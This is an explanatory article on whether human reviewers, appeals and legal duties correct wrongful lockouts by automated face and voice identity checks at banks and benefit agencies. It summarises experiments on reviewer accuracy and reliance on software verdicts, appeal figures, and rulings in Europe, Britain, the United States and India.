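Where publicity did help, the institution often already had good evidence of the person's identity. Dalziel had told Santander in March that she was transitioning and says she gave it her deed poll, the legal record of her new name. When she rang in July, she answered the security questions correctly. The representative needed a reason to look for this evidence and the authority to rely on it.

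## Whether human review and appeals correct the errors

Institutions usually promise that a human reviewer can correct the software's mistakes. Experiments give little reason to trust a reviewer who only looks at the same photograph or listens to the same voice. In one 2026 test, reviewers rejected a third of genuine people. Review is more promising when the reviewer sees something new, such as a second document. But in 2021, claimants in many American states waited hours to show one. Most blocked people never sought a review, according to the best available counts.

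### Comparing a stranger's face with a photograph

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of photographs each. Three pairs showed the same person on different days, and nine showed two different people whom commercial software had wrongly matched. The photographs were sharp and well lit, and the volunteers had no time limit. The software had accepted all of the genuine pairs, but the volunteers accepted only 67 percent of them, with "not sure" counted as a refusal.

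They also accepted 8.5 percent of impostors at the software's loosest setting and 21 percent at its strictest. A stricter setting lets fewer impostors through, but the ones it does let through look more like their victims.

The 67 percent figure may underestimate how well people do in everyday use. The researchers picked genuine pairs that the software had only just accepted, and three-quarters of all pairs showed two different people, which may have made participants suspicious. But a locked-out customer appeals after the software has rejected their photograph, so a reviewer may well find that pair even harder.

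The quality of the photographs greatly affects how accurately people match faces. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites a standard test with front-facing, well-lit portraits, on which 300 untrained people got 89.9 percent right. On another test, in which pose, lighting and expression varied, 60 people got 66 percent right. If a selfie failed because the room was dark, a reviewer who receives the same selfie will also have trouble matching it.

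Checking identities for a living doesn't seem to make people better at it. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, tested 848 American notaries (officials who verify people signing legal documents), 67 bank employees and 35 students. Each person checked 30 mock driving licences, each against a second photograph. The groups did about equally well, and neither years in the job nor the number of weekly checks made a difference to accuracy. The notaries' average scores correspond to refusing roughly one genuine person in seven and accepting more than one impostor in four.

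In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent photographs. On a separate test, they were no more accurate than students, though some officers did very well.

*Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* notes that trained facial examiners, who compare faces feature by feature for investigations and courts, consistently outperform the public. But ordinary courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by about 6 percent or not at all, according to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*. An institution would probably gain more by testing its staff and giving face comparisons to the most accurate than by sending everyone on a short course.

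### Judging a voice by ear

People do no better with unfamiliar voices. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) asked 1,768 people whether a single recording was real or synthetic. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) gave the two tasks to separate groups.

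| Task | Listeners | Genuine voices accepted | Synthetic voices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person? (Tang and Groh) | 1,290 | 69% | 59% |
| Same person? (Barrington and colleagues) | 304 | 100% (median listener) | 83% (median listener) |
| Real or synthetic? (Müller and Choong) | 1,768 | 64% | 29% |
| Real or synthetic? (Barrington and colleagues) | 300 | 67% | 39% |

In three of the four tests, listeners refused about a third of genuine voices. The rate was lower in the fourth, probably in part because each speaker had made all their clips for the same research project. Tang and Groh's listeners accepted 91 percent of pairs cut from a single recording, but only 69 percent when the same person spoke in two different recordings. A bank customer who enrolled at home and now calls from a station is also being compared across two different recordings.

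Listeners may also be growing more suspicious. People accepted 72.7 percent of real voices in a 2021 version of the game that Müller and Choong used, but only 64.1 percent in 2026. Their success at spotting fakes hardly changed. The later game used different recordings, which may explain part of the drop. But if call-centre staff have become warier in the same way, they will refuse more honest callers without catching more impostors.

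Two small studies found even worse performance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged scam-call scripts and got 37.5 percent right, worse than guessing. But they heard only 16 clips, with two human speakers. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people also did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. They had to mark which parts of a recording sounded fake, so someone who marked half of a fake clip scored only half.

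In most larger studies, people detect deepfakes somewhat better than chance. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) finds that many earlier accuracy results fall between 60 and 80 percent, and Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people beat chance with both faces and voices. That is not accurate enough for an agent deciding who gets into an account. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a detector of synthetic speech flags 100 callers and 98 of them are honest. An agent judging by ear, with the same accuracy as Müller and Choong's listeners, would refuse 35 honest callers and catch one or two fraudsters.

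Practice helps a little. Müller and Choong's players improved from 67 to 71 percent with feedback after every clip, but a call-centre agent may never find out whether they judged a caller correctly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training didn't improve people's judgments. Knowing the speaker may help more. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone that fools strangers may not fool a partner or friend.

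### When the software is wrong

A reviewer usually sees the software's result as well as the evidence. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured the effect of seeing such a result on 129 people who each judged 78 pairs of faces. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and answered, then saw the result from a simulated face recognition system and could change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

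The system's advice raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, but they would have done better still by accepting every verdict. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its verdict cut their accuracy by 31 percent when they had been given ten seconds to look and by about 45 percent when they had been given less. The difference between those two figures could be chance, because the system made so few errors.

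The counts behind these averages suggest that deferring to the system is often sensible. Participants switched to the system's correct answer 1,513 times and gave up their own correct answer for its wrong one 138 times, so switching helped about eleven times as often as it hurt. But that system was right 12 times out of 13. The software may be wrong about most customers in a queue of blocked ones, as in the earlier illustration where 85 percent of flagged claimants were honest. An agent who has learned to trust the software on ordinary cases will then repeatedly confirm its mistakes.

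The participants were members of the public who could no longer see the faces when they answered, so professionals who can look again may be better at resisting bad advice. When the system was wrong, participants who had been guessing switched to its answer in 33 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for those who had felt certain.

Experiments with more accurate systems had similar results. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) gave 160 people advice from a system that was right 95 percent of the time. On average, the participants still did worse than the system alone, although a few reached 100 percent accuracy.

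The way the software presents its result also matters. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" drifted towards accepting everyone, including impostors. People who saw a similarity score drifted less and more slowly. An agent whose screen shows only "failed" could plausibly drift towards rejecting everyone, though the study wasn't about appeals. Showing the score would at least let the agent see when someone had narrowly missed the threshold.

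### A second look or new evidence

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, relies on findings like these in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. The policies assume that overseers can tell when the algorithm is wrong, but Green argues that people mostly can't, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice. He concludes that oversight protects hardly anyone, yet makes a faulty system look safe and shifts blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who approved its output. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review both before the system goes live.

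The strongest argument for appeals is that a reviewer can ask for evidence the software didn't have, take time to consider it, and have the authority to act on it. None of the face and voice experiments tested this kind of review.

ID.me's human referees, for example, check identity documents by video call. ID.me (2022) told Congress in a letter that claimants had to show either two strong documents, such as a passport and a driving licence, or one strong document and two weaker ones. This route suits people who are missing from the records or don't match them, such as young adults, people living abroad and people who have just married and changed their name. ID.me says its referees had verified more than 4.3 million people by April 2022, most of whom would probably have failed older checks.

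That total doesn't show how many impostors also got through, and referees still have to compare a face with a photograph. But a second document can settle doubts about a name or address that a selfie can't. Hua and colleagues found that people who felt certain rarely gave in to a wrong verdict, so firmer evidence may also make reviewers more willing to overrule the software.

The experiments therefore support Green's objection to review that is only a second look at the same evidence. They don't refute the case for review based on new evidence, but an agency that promises such review may not pay for enough staff to do it. Requiring agencies to show in advance that review works, as Green demands, would expose that problem before people lost money.

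### Getting through to a reviewer

ID.me's average video wait in April 2021 was four hours or more in 14 of 21 states. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that it was nearly six hours in Washington state. The subcommittee also reported that in 2021 about 15 percent of American adults had no smartphone and 23 percent had no desktop or laptop computer.

ID.me verified nearly 10 million unemployment claimants between March 2020 and February 2022. If 10 to 15 percent of them needed a video call, as the company's general figures suggest, the queue served 1 to 1.5 million people.

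ID.me called the waits "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud" and said it had since added staff, according to CyberScoop's *ID.me misled IRS on processing times for identity verification, congressional investigators found*. Fraud probably did lengthen the queue, because impostors who failed the selfie check could join it too, but how much is unclear. The company's chief executive had put unemployment fraud at more than $400 billion, while the Labor Department's inspector general had found $45.7 billion in potential fraud in claims data. ID.me pointed to other high estimates but could not tell the congressional committees how it had calculated its own. An agency that tightens its checks during a wave of fraud will also flag more honest people, so it should expect to need more referees then.

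People without a suitable device had few alternatives. ID.me's chief executive had promised a national network of in-person kiosks from 1 June 2021, but none had opened by July, according to the Benton Institute's *Identification software issues bar many from unemployment benefits*. In November the company began offering in-person checks through a partner with more than 650 locations. By the following April only New Jersey had bought the service, and claimants there needed an invitation from the state to use it.

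Some people also had to satisfy one reviewer before they could reach another. ID.me compared new selfies with those of existing users to catch criminals using several identities. In its second letter, ID.me (2022) said this search flagged about 8 users in 10,000. A staff member then reviewed the flagged users and offered another route, such as a video call, only if fraud seemed unlikely. An honest person who resembled another user therefore depended on a judgment that people make badly in experiments.

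### What appeal success rates leave out

In summer 2020, Florida and Georgia offered ID.me verification to people whose claims the states' own fraud tools had flagged or blocked. ID.me's first letter gives the results. The table also includes Californians whom the state disqualified during the pandemic, mostly over identity documents.

| | People or claims blocked | Sought review | Succeeded | Success among those who sought review | Successes as a share of everyone blocked |
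|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, identity check | 52,000 | 13,500 | 11,600 | 86% | 22% |
| Georgia, identity check | 78,000 | 19,000 | 14,000 | 74% | 18% |
| California, formal appeal | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 156,000 | 78% | 5% |

The error rate of Florida's fraud tools is unknown, because nobody established whether the 38,500 flagged people who never tried to verify their identity were genuine. Critics could cite 86 percent, the share of those who tried who passed, and defenders could cite 22 percent, the share of all flagged people who passed. If everyone who passed was genuine and everyone who tried and failed was not, between 22 and 96 percent of the flags were mistakes. The low figure assumes that everyone who never tried was a criminal, and the high figure assumes that they were all genuine.

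The missing number is the share of *genuine* people who sought review:

error rate = successes as a share of everyone blocked ÷ share of genuine people who sought review

If half of the genuine claimants Florida flagged tried to verify, the error rate was 22.4 ÷ 0.5, or about 45 percent. If only a third tried, it was about 67 percent. Thieves have more reason than honest people to avoid a camera, so the true error rate will normally be lower than the success rate among those who try. On that assumption, between 22 and 86 percent of Florida's flags were wrong. The range is wide, but even at the low end, more than a fifth of the people flagged were not criminals.

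California's low figure in the last column doesn't mean that its decisions were more accurate, because only 6 percent of people appealed, and a formal appeal takes more effort than an identity check on a phone. Making appeals harder could lower the figure further.

Speed also varied. According to ID.me, claimants who passed verification in a Florida pilot with about 13,500 users had their claims processed within 24 hours, while states that reviewed claims by hand often took weeks or months. Less than a year later, claimants in several states were waiting hours just to speak to a referee.

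Bank customers in Britain normally have to complain to the bank before going to the ombudsman, and some drop out at each stage, before a successful complaint can be counted. Ms F, whom Monzo locked out over a voice recording, waited about 18 months for a provisional decision. To turn complaint results into an error rate, a bank would have to publish how many accounts it had blocked and how many of the affected customers complained. It would also need a follow-up sample like the one suggested earlier for benefit agencies.

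### Impostors and bribes

Giving staff more power to help honest people who are locked out also gives criminals a way in. Criminals can flatter, frighten or bribe an agent who can override the checks, which they can't do to a face-matching algorithm. A criminal who succeeds with one agent gets past every other control. Strict automated checks may make the help desk the easiest target. Security questions are a weak defence because, as ID.me points out, criminals can easily get the personal information needed to answer them.

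Papesh describes a serious failure of a human identity check. In 2008 con artists befriended and murdered Clifford Lambert, a 75-year-old art dealer in California. A man posing as Lambert then went to a notary, who checked his identity document, failed to notice that the face did not match, and witnessed a power of attorney. The group took about $200,000 from Lambert's accounts and later returned to the same notary to sign over other assets.

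Fraud over the phone also causes losses, such as the estimated $2.2 million in redirected Social Security payments, but bribery can cost far more. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid overseas support agents to copy customers' data, and it estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. Those agents sold data rather than overrides of identity checks, but criminals would presumably pay for overrides too.

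An impostor who keeps trying is more likely to get through. At the software's strictest setting, the reviewers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21 percent of impostors on average. At that rate, an impostor who tries three reviewers, each judging independently, has a 51 percent chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.79³). An institution can stop this by keeping one record of all attempts, so that the third reviewer knows about the first two refusals.

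Requiring two people to approve every override is a common defense against both deception and bribery. It works well against bribery because the criminal has to corrupt two employees. But if both approvers compare the same two faces, and their errors are independent, they will accept 4 percent of impostors and only 45 percent of genuine people. It makes more sense for the second person to check something different, such as whether the first followed the procedure and whether the documents support the decision.

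There is little evidence that such controls reduce losses. The savings that the Social Security Administration claims for its telephone screening, for example, depend on assuming that callers who gave up were thieves. In Lambert's case, the notary had recorded the impostor's fingerprint. This didn't prevent the theft, but it led to the conviction of six people, and checks that leave such evidence may deter criminals who know about them.

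Suppose 100 blocked customers reach a reviewer, 85 of them honest, and the reviewer accepts 67 percent of honest people and 21 percent of impostors. The reviewer lets in about 57 honest people and 3 impostors. At the earlier illustrative costs of £500 for each lockout and £1,000 for each fraud, review prevents about £28,500 of harm and causes about £3,000. On these rough figures, even a poor reviewer is worth having, though 28 honest people remain locked out.

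With the same 85 honest customers, review would start to do more harm than good if about 136 impostors joined the queue. A help desk that criminals are targeting could face that many, and the security objection would then be correct if reviewers relied on faces alone. If a second document or a letter to a known address halved the impostors' success rate without turning away more honest people, it would take twice as many impostors to reach that point.

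## What courts and regulators require

Because institutions lose little by locking out honest people, the law sometimes has to make them provide a good reviewer or a second way in. Courts and regulators have imposed four main duties: to tell people what happened and why, to offer another way to prove identity, to let a person overrule the software, and to end a freeze by a set date. India's written rules go further than those of Europe, Britain or the United States. Yet in November 2026, a year and a half after its main judgment on the subject, the Indian Supreme Court was threatening officials with contempt because blind people still couldn't complete a common face check by themselves.

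### Notice and reasons

For years, British banks could close an account on two months' notice without saying why. Regulations made in 2025 raise the notice to 90 days and require an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. They cover only contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so a customer of 30 years may gain nothing. The main exceptions concern money-laundering law and suspected serious crime.

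When a bank in Britain blocks a card or login rather than closing the account, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require it to give its reasons before the block or immediately afterwards, unless doing so would undermine reasonable security measures or break the law. The bank must lift the block once the reasons no longer apply.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on how much an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software had used their data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. For an identity check,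 that could mean telling an applicant that the address on their card didn't match the records. NIST's standard discourages giving that kind of detail because a thief could use it.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (2025), requires an officer to record the reasons for rejecting an application, but its amendment doesn't require banks to send those reasons to the applicant. The record helps an ombudsman or a court later, but not an applicant who needs to know right away whether to photograph the card again.

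In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused a loan to specific reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank that refuses to open an account because of a consumer report must name the company that supplied the report. People whose bank freezes their account have no comparable general right to a reason.

### When a bank must keep a secret

A bank that suspects money laundering must report it and keep the report secret. The Financial Action Task Force's international standard forbids staff to disclose that they are filing a report. In Britain, an employee who reveals a report in a way likely to prejudice an investigation can go to prison for up to two years under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. American law bans banks from telling customers about a report even if the disclosure would be harmless.

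These rules protect the report, but they let a bank tell customers more than many are told. Under American regulations, the underlying facts, transactions and documents are not confidential. A bank can therefore ask a shop owner where a cash deposit came from and what invoices support it. It can usually also confirm that it has restricted the account, name the person handling the case, give a date for the next update and explain how to complain. If it sends the same letter to everyone whose account it restricts, the letter does not reveal whether the bank filed a report.

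Staff still have good reason to be cautious. Even a question can alert a criminal, and employees risk prosecution for saying too much but at most a complaint for saying too little. This is probably one reason they stay silent even when secrecy isn't needed, such as when a photograph is blurred.

When a bank can't tell a customer the reason for a decision, it can tell a regulator, court or ombudsman. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the company argued that its method was a trade secret. The court said the company should show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see. Britain's ombudsman similarly examined First Direct's confidential explanation of its voice system. The customer has to trust whoever reviews the material, but someone outside the bank has checked the reason.

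### Another way to prove identity

Pragya Prasun survived an acid attack that badly damaged her face and eyes. When she tried to open an account with ICICI Bank, staff insisted that she blink to show that her photograph was live, and she couldn't. After an outcry on social media, an executive offered to make an exception for her, according to ThePrint's *An acid attack survivor could not blink for bank KYC* (2025). The bank's exception didn't apply to other companies' checks, and she had trouble again when she tried to buy a SIM card, so she and other survivors went to the Supreme Court.

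The court heard their case together with one brought by Amar Jain, a blind lawyer. He objected to checks that ask customers to line up their face with a camera, read a code off the screen or enter a one-time password within 30 seconds. These steps are part of *know your customer* (KYC) procedures, the identity checks that anti-money-laundering law requires.

In *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others*, the regulators replied that none of them had made blinking compulsory (Mahadevan, 2025). The Reserve Bank's rules let an official test liveness by asking varied questions on a video call. The securities regulator mentioned nodding and facial expressions. The telecoms regulator said customer checks were outside its powers, and the Reserve Bank said it couldn't amend the government's money-laundering rules.

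All of that may be correct, and it helps explain why the problem lasted. The rules allowed several tests, the bank's staff accepted only one, and no regulator had stepped in. Some written rules were also restrictive. The pension regulator accepted a thumbprint instead of a signature only on paper applications, and only if two people attested to it.

The telecoms department had already shown that a regulator can restore an alternative within weeks of a complaint. It ended paper-based checks on 1 January 2024 to make the process more secure. Prasun complained on 12 February, and on 19 March the department allowed them again for exceptional cases, including disabled customers.

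The court decided both cases on 30 April 2025. It accepted that identity checks are needed to prevent fraud and money laundering, then reasoned in three steps:

1. The petitioners are disabled within the meaning of the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016, which gives them a right to accessible services and reasonable accommodation. The court had earlier called this Act a "super-statute" and held that denying a right under it also violates the constitution.
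2. Article 21 of the constitution protects life and liberty, including dignity. People increasingly reach banking, health care and welfare through digital systems, so Article 21 must protect access to those systems.
3. Read with the constitution's guarantees of equality, Article 21 obliges the state to make digital services usable by everyone. The court called this a "constitutional imperative" and no longer merely a matter of policy.

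The first step was enough to decide the case for Prasun and Jain. The other two could apply to many more people, because the judgment also mentions rural, elderly and poor people and linguistic minorities. But most of its 20 directions are about disability.

| Purpose | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| Accessible design (5 directions) | Follow accessibility standards and appoint an officer for them in each department; audit services and test them with blind users; buy or design accessible products; make online public services accessible; meet web accessibility guidelines |
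| Other ways to prove identity (6) | Alternatives to blinking; video checks that don't require it; thumbprints; wider use of one-time passwords in face-to-face checks; paper forms; reuse of a check that the customer has already passed elsewhere |
| Accessible information (2) | Sign language, captions and audio description; Braille, easy-to-read and voice formats |
| Help and review (3) | A complaints channel; human review of rejected applications; a telephone or video helpline |
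| Administration (4) | Record customers' disabilities; publicise the alternatives; train staff; have the Reserve Bank monitor compliance |

Under the direction on reusing a completed check, one institution could share the result with another if the customer consents. This could help people who struggle with each new check, but it could also spread mistakes. If the first institution wrongly passed an impostor, the second would receive that result.

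Simte (2025) points out in *Access Denied?* that the ruling doesn't directly cover labourers whose fingerprints have worn away or older people whose irises no longer scan, although both groups regularly lose rations, pensions or wages. Simte thinks they could use the ruling to bring their own cases. Someone with a cracked camera would find that harder, at least under the disability part of the reasoning.

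European law can require an alternative to biometric checks through its rules on consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to face and voice data used to identify people. A bank often needs the customer's explicit consent to process this data, and consent isn't valid if the customer can't refuse without suffering for it. A bank that relies on consent must therefore offer another way to prove identity, including to people who could pass the biometric check but would rather not take it. The Indian judgment doesn't protect that group. The European protection also has a gap, because an institution doesn't need consent if it can rely on a law passed for reasons of substantial public interest.

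### How far Indian regulators have complied

The directions set no deadlines. Within two weeks, the Department of Telecommunications (2025) sent phone companies a circular that linked to the judgment and told them to comply, but did not explain what they should change. In August, the Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025) told banks and other financial firms to take "appropriate measures".

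The Reserve Bank of India's amendment, issued the same day, has more substance. Under it, liveness checks must not exclude anyone with special needs, and banks may not reject an application "without application of mind", an Indian legal phrase that means without actually considering the case. The second rule protects every applicant, whereas the court had ordered human review only where accessibility problems prevented verification. But the amendment lists no alternatives to blinking, and it doesn't give a named officer the power to override the software, which the court had required.

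The amendment also added Aadhaar face authentication to the methods the rules recognise. Jain went back to the Supreme Court, arguing that many blind and low-vision people still couldn't use face authentication without help, and that getting help meant giving up their privacy. On 16 November 2026 the court ordered the government and the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, to set out what they had done and give a fixed timetable. It warned them of contempt proceedings if they didn't (Mohanty, 2026, *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*).

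That dispute concerns one kind of check, so it doesn't show that banks ignored the rest of the judgment. It's hard to tell whether they obeyed, because neither Reserve Bank document requires them to publish how many rejected applications were reviewed by a person or how many rejections were overturned. Prasun's case began because a bank used a narrower test than the rules allowed, and a general instruction to comply won't show whether another bank is doing the same.

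### A person who can overrule the software

The sixteenth Indian direction requires "a designated human officer" with the power to override automated rejections and approve applications case by case. European law gives many more people a right to human review, but is less specific about who the reviewer should be.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A decision based on biometric data needs explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

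A failed selfie probably doesn't count as a significant decision if the customer can get in another way two minutes later, but it very likely does if the customer is then refused a benefit or can't reach their bank account. Article 22 is therefore better suited to lockouts than to individual false rejections, and an institution with a good fallback route faces less legal risk under it.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, made an automated decision when it produced a credit score, if a bank drew strongly on that score. SCHUFA had argued that it decided nothing because the bank was the one that refused the loan. The ruling made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by buying its checks from a vendor and having an employee sign off on the results. The case concerned credit scores, but by the same logic an identity company could be making the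 decision if its "fail" leads almost automatically to a refusal.

Britain loosened its version of the rule in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025's changes on automated decisions took effect. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions without human involvement, but they must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and have a human intervene if asked. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometrics used for identification. A fraud score built from payment records will usually fall under the looser rules, while a voice match that locks out the same customer will usually fall under the tighter ones.

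The British Act treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. That test came too late to apply to HM Revenue & Customs' child benefit suspensions, but the tax authority's defence, that employees had opened the cases, shows what future disputes will be about. Opening a case because of a computer match may not count as meaningful involvement.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act might seem the obvious place for stronger protection, since it puts duties such as human oversight on "high-risk" systems. Its list of those systems leaves out most of the checks that lock people out:

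- The biometric entry covers remote identification but excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A bank's selfie or voice check fits that exclusion.
- The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, and no other entry covers a bank's ordinary payment monitoring.
- A separate entry covers public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. It contains no exception for fraud detection, so software that helps to stop someone's benefit may count as high-risk.

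A benefit claimant may therefore gain more from the Act than a bank customer with the same problem. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for systems on this list until December 2027 at the latest. The delay would not affect checks that aren't on the list, for which the GDPR remains the main protection.

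The exclusion of one-to-one checks is reasonable as far as surveillance is concerned. A camera that searches a crowd threatens the privacy of everyone in it, while a selfie check compares one willing person with their own document. But this reasoning doesn't account for people being locked out, which can happen without any surveillance.

In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, governs how federal agencies use AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects, such as decisions about access to government services. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also told agencies to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The 2025 memorandum does not cover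 state unemployment agencies, which carried out most of the lockouts described earlier, or banks.

### A hearing before the benefit stops

In the United States, the older protection for benefits is the Constitution, which bars the government from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments. It held that New York had to give recipients notice with reasons and a hearing *before* cutting them off, because a person wrongly deprived of welfare may have nothing to live on while they appeal.

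Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. Courts now weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to make mistakes and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

The same test can apply to California's mass stop of December 2020. The safeguard would be the 30 days' notice that the state's Legislative Analyst later suggested.

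- **The loss.** People who had recently lost their jobs went without about $330 a week for several weeks. Unemployment insurance, like disability insurance and unlike welfare, isn't reserved for people in poverty, which weakens the claim somewhat.
- **The risk of error.** At least 55 percent of those cut off, about 600,000 people, later proved their identity. Notice would have let many of them do so before the money stopped.
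- **The cost.** Another 30 days of payments on the remaining 500,000 claims would have come to about $700 million (500,000 × $330 × 30 ÷ 7), some of it to genuine claimants who never got through the check.

During the same 30 days, the 600,000 genuine claimants would have received about $850 million on time. The state eventually paid them, but it would have recovered little of what went to thieves, so comparing the two sums doesn't show whether stopping payments was justified. A court might well have accepted a pause of a few days for the most suspicious claims. Stopping all 1.1 million without warning is much harder to defend, because the state had no quick way to tell which were genuine.

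A federal statute gives unemployment claimants a further argument. In *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state could not stop paying someone it had found eligible merely because the employer had appealed. People who have never been approved are in a weaker position, because the Court has left open whether applicants have the same constitutional protection as recipients. The most common identity checks affect this group because they take place when people first apply.

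In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the case over automated fraud findings, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for a violation of due process under the state constitution. The $20 million settlement followed.

The constitutional guarantee restricts the government, so it does not bind a private bank. A bank customer must rely on the contract, which the bank wrote, and on consumer statutes aimed mainly at unauthorised or mistaken transfers. A claimant could therefore have had a right to a hearing when California stopped the benefit, but only a contract dispute when Bank of America froze the card used to pay it.

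### Limits on a freeze

India now has one of the more detailed timetables for bank freezes. On 4 August 2026 the Supreme Court told the Reserve Bank to write a standard procedure for holding money linked to cyber fraud and *money mules*, people who let criminals pass stolen funds through their accounts. Indians lost about 225 billion rupees to cybercrime in 2025, according to figures cited in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026).

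Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* describes the draft published in September, under which banks would hold only the disputed sum and customers could keep using the rest. EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026) adds that the draft allowed holds on a whole account only as a last resort. The Reserve Bank issued the final rules on 27 November, with much shorter deadlines. The last column follows Gupta's account of the version for urban co-operative banks; five other categories of bank have parallel rules.

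| | September draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Monitoring software flags a transaction of 1,000 rupees or more | A high degree of suspicion, with approval from a more senior level |
| Time for the customer to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Time for the bank to decide after that | 10 days | 7 days |
| Longest hold without a legal order | 60 days | 30 days |
| Whole-account holds | Last resort | Allowed, but not mechanically |
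| Start date | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 at the latest |

A customer who explains on the first day should have a decision within a week. If the bank isn't persuaded, it reports the matter to the police, and the hold should end on the thirty-first day unless an authority orders otherwise. This is better than the draft for most honest customers, but worse for someone who misses the message for eight days because they are in hospital or their phone is broken. Under the draft, they could still have answered in time. After its own failure, HM Revenue & Customs decided to give people a month to reply before stopping any payments.

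According to Gupta, the bank must lift the hold on day 31 "provided it is satisfied" with its own further checks. If a bank that is not satisfied can keep holding the money, the 30-day limit is much weaker than it looks. Gupta also doubts that a small co-operative bank can judge these cases as well as a large one with a fraud desk open all night. In Singapore, by contrast, the police decide when to restrict the account of someone being scammed, and the bank carries out the order.

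Banks that place a debit hold on a suspicious transaction must give the customer the reasons, the steps for getting the hold removed and an officer's contact details. Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) reports that banks must send this notice promptly if they have the customer's phone number or email address, and otherwise by the end of the next working day. Under the draft, banks would also continue to file separate suspicious transaction reports with India's financial intelligence unit, so a bank could give a customer reasons for the hold without disclosing any report.

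Banks must also record the dates of every hold and the reasons for it, and keep those records for five years. If the Reserve Bank collects them, it can calculate how long holds last and how many end without a police order. HM Revenue & Customs and California could not do this for their own stoppages.

The definition of a highly suspicious account includes accounts used "knowingly or unknowingly" to receive the proceeds of a fraud, so it could cover even an honest shopkeeper whose customer paid with stolen money. However, Business Standard notes that a suspicious transaction doesn't automatically make an account highly suspicious.

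The warning against mechanical holds responds to a real risk. *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors* (Singh, 2026) sets out a business's challenge in the Delhi High Court to a UCO Bank circular of April 2026. The business argued that the circular provided for real-time blocking merely because an account had passed a limit the bank had chosen itself, and that this was arbitrary and went beyond the Reserve Bank's rules.

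In Britain, how long a bank can hold a payment depends on why it stopped the money. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding its customer can delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. It must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what information the bank needs. If the bank suspects money laundering and asks the National Crime Agency for permission to proceed, the agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal stops the transaction for 31 days, and a court can extend that by up to 186 more. An innocent customer could therefore wait more than seven months, though a court would have to approve most of that time.

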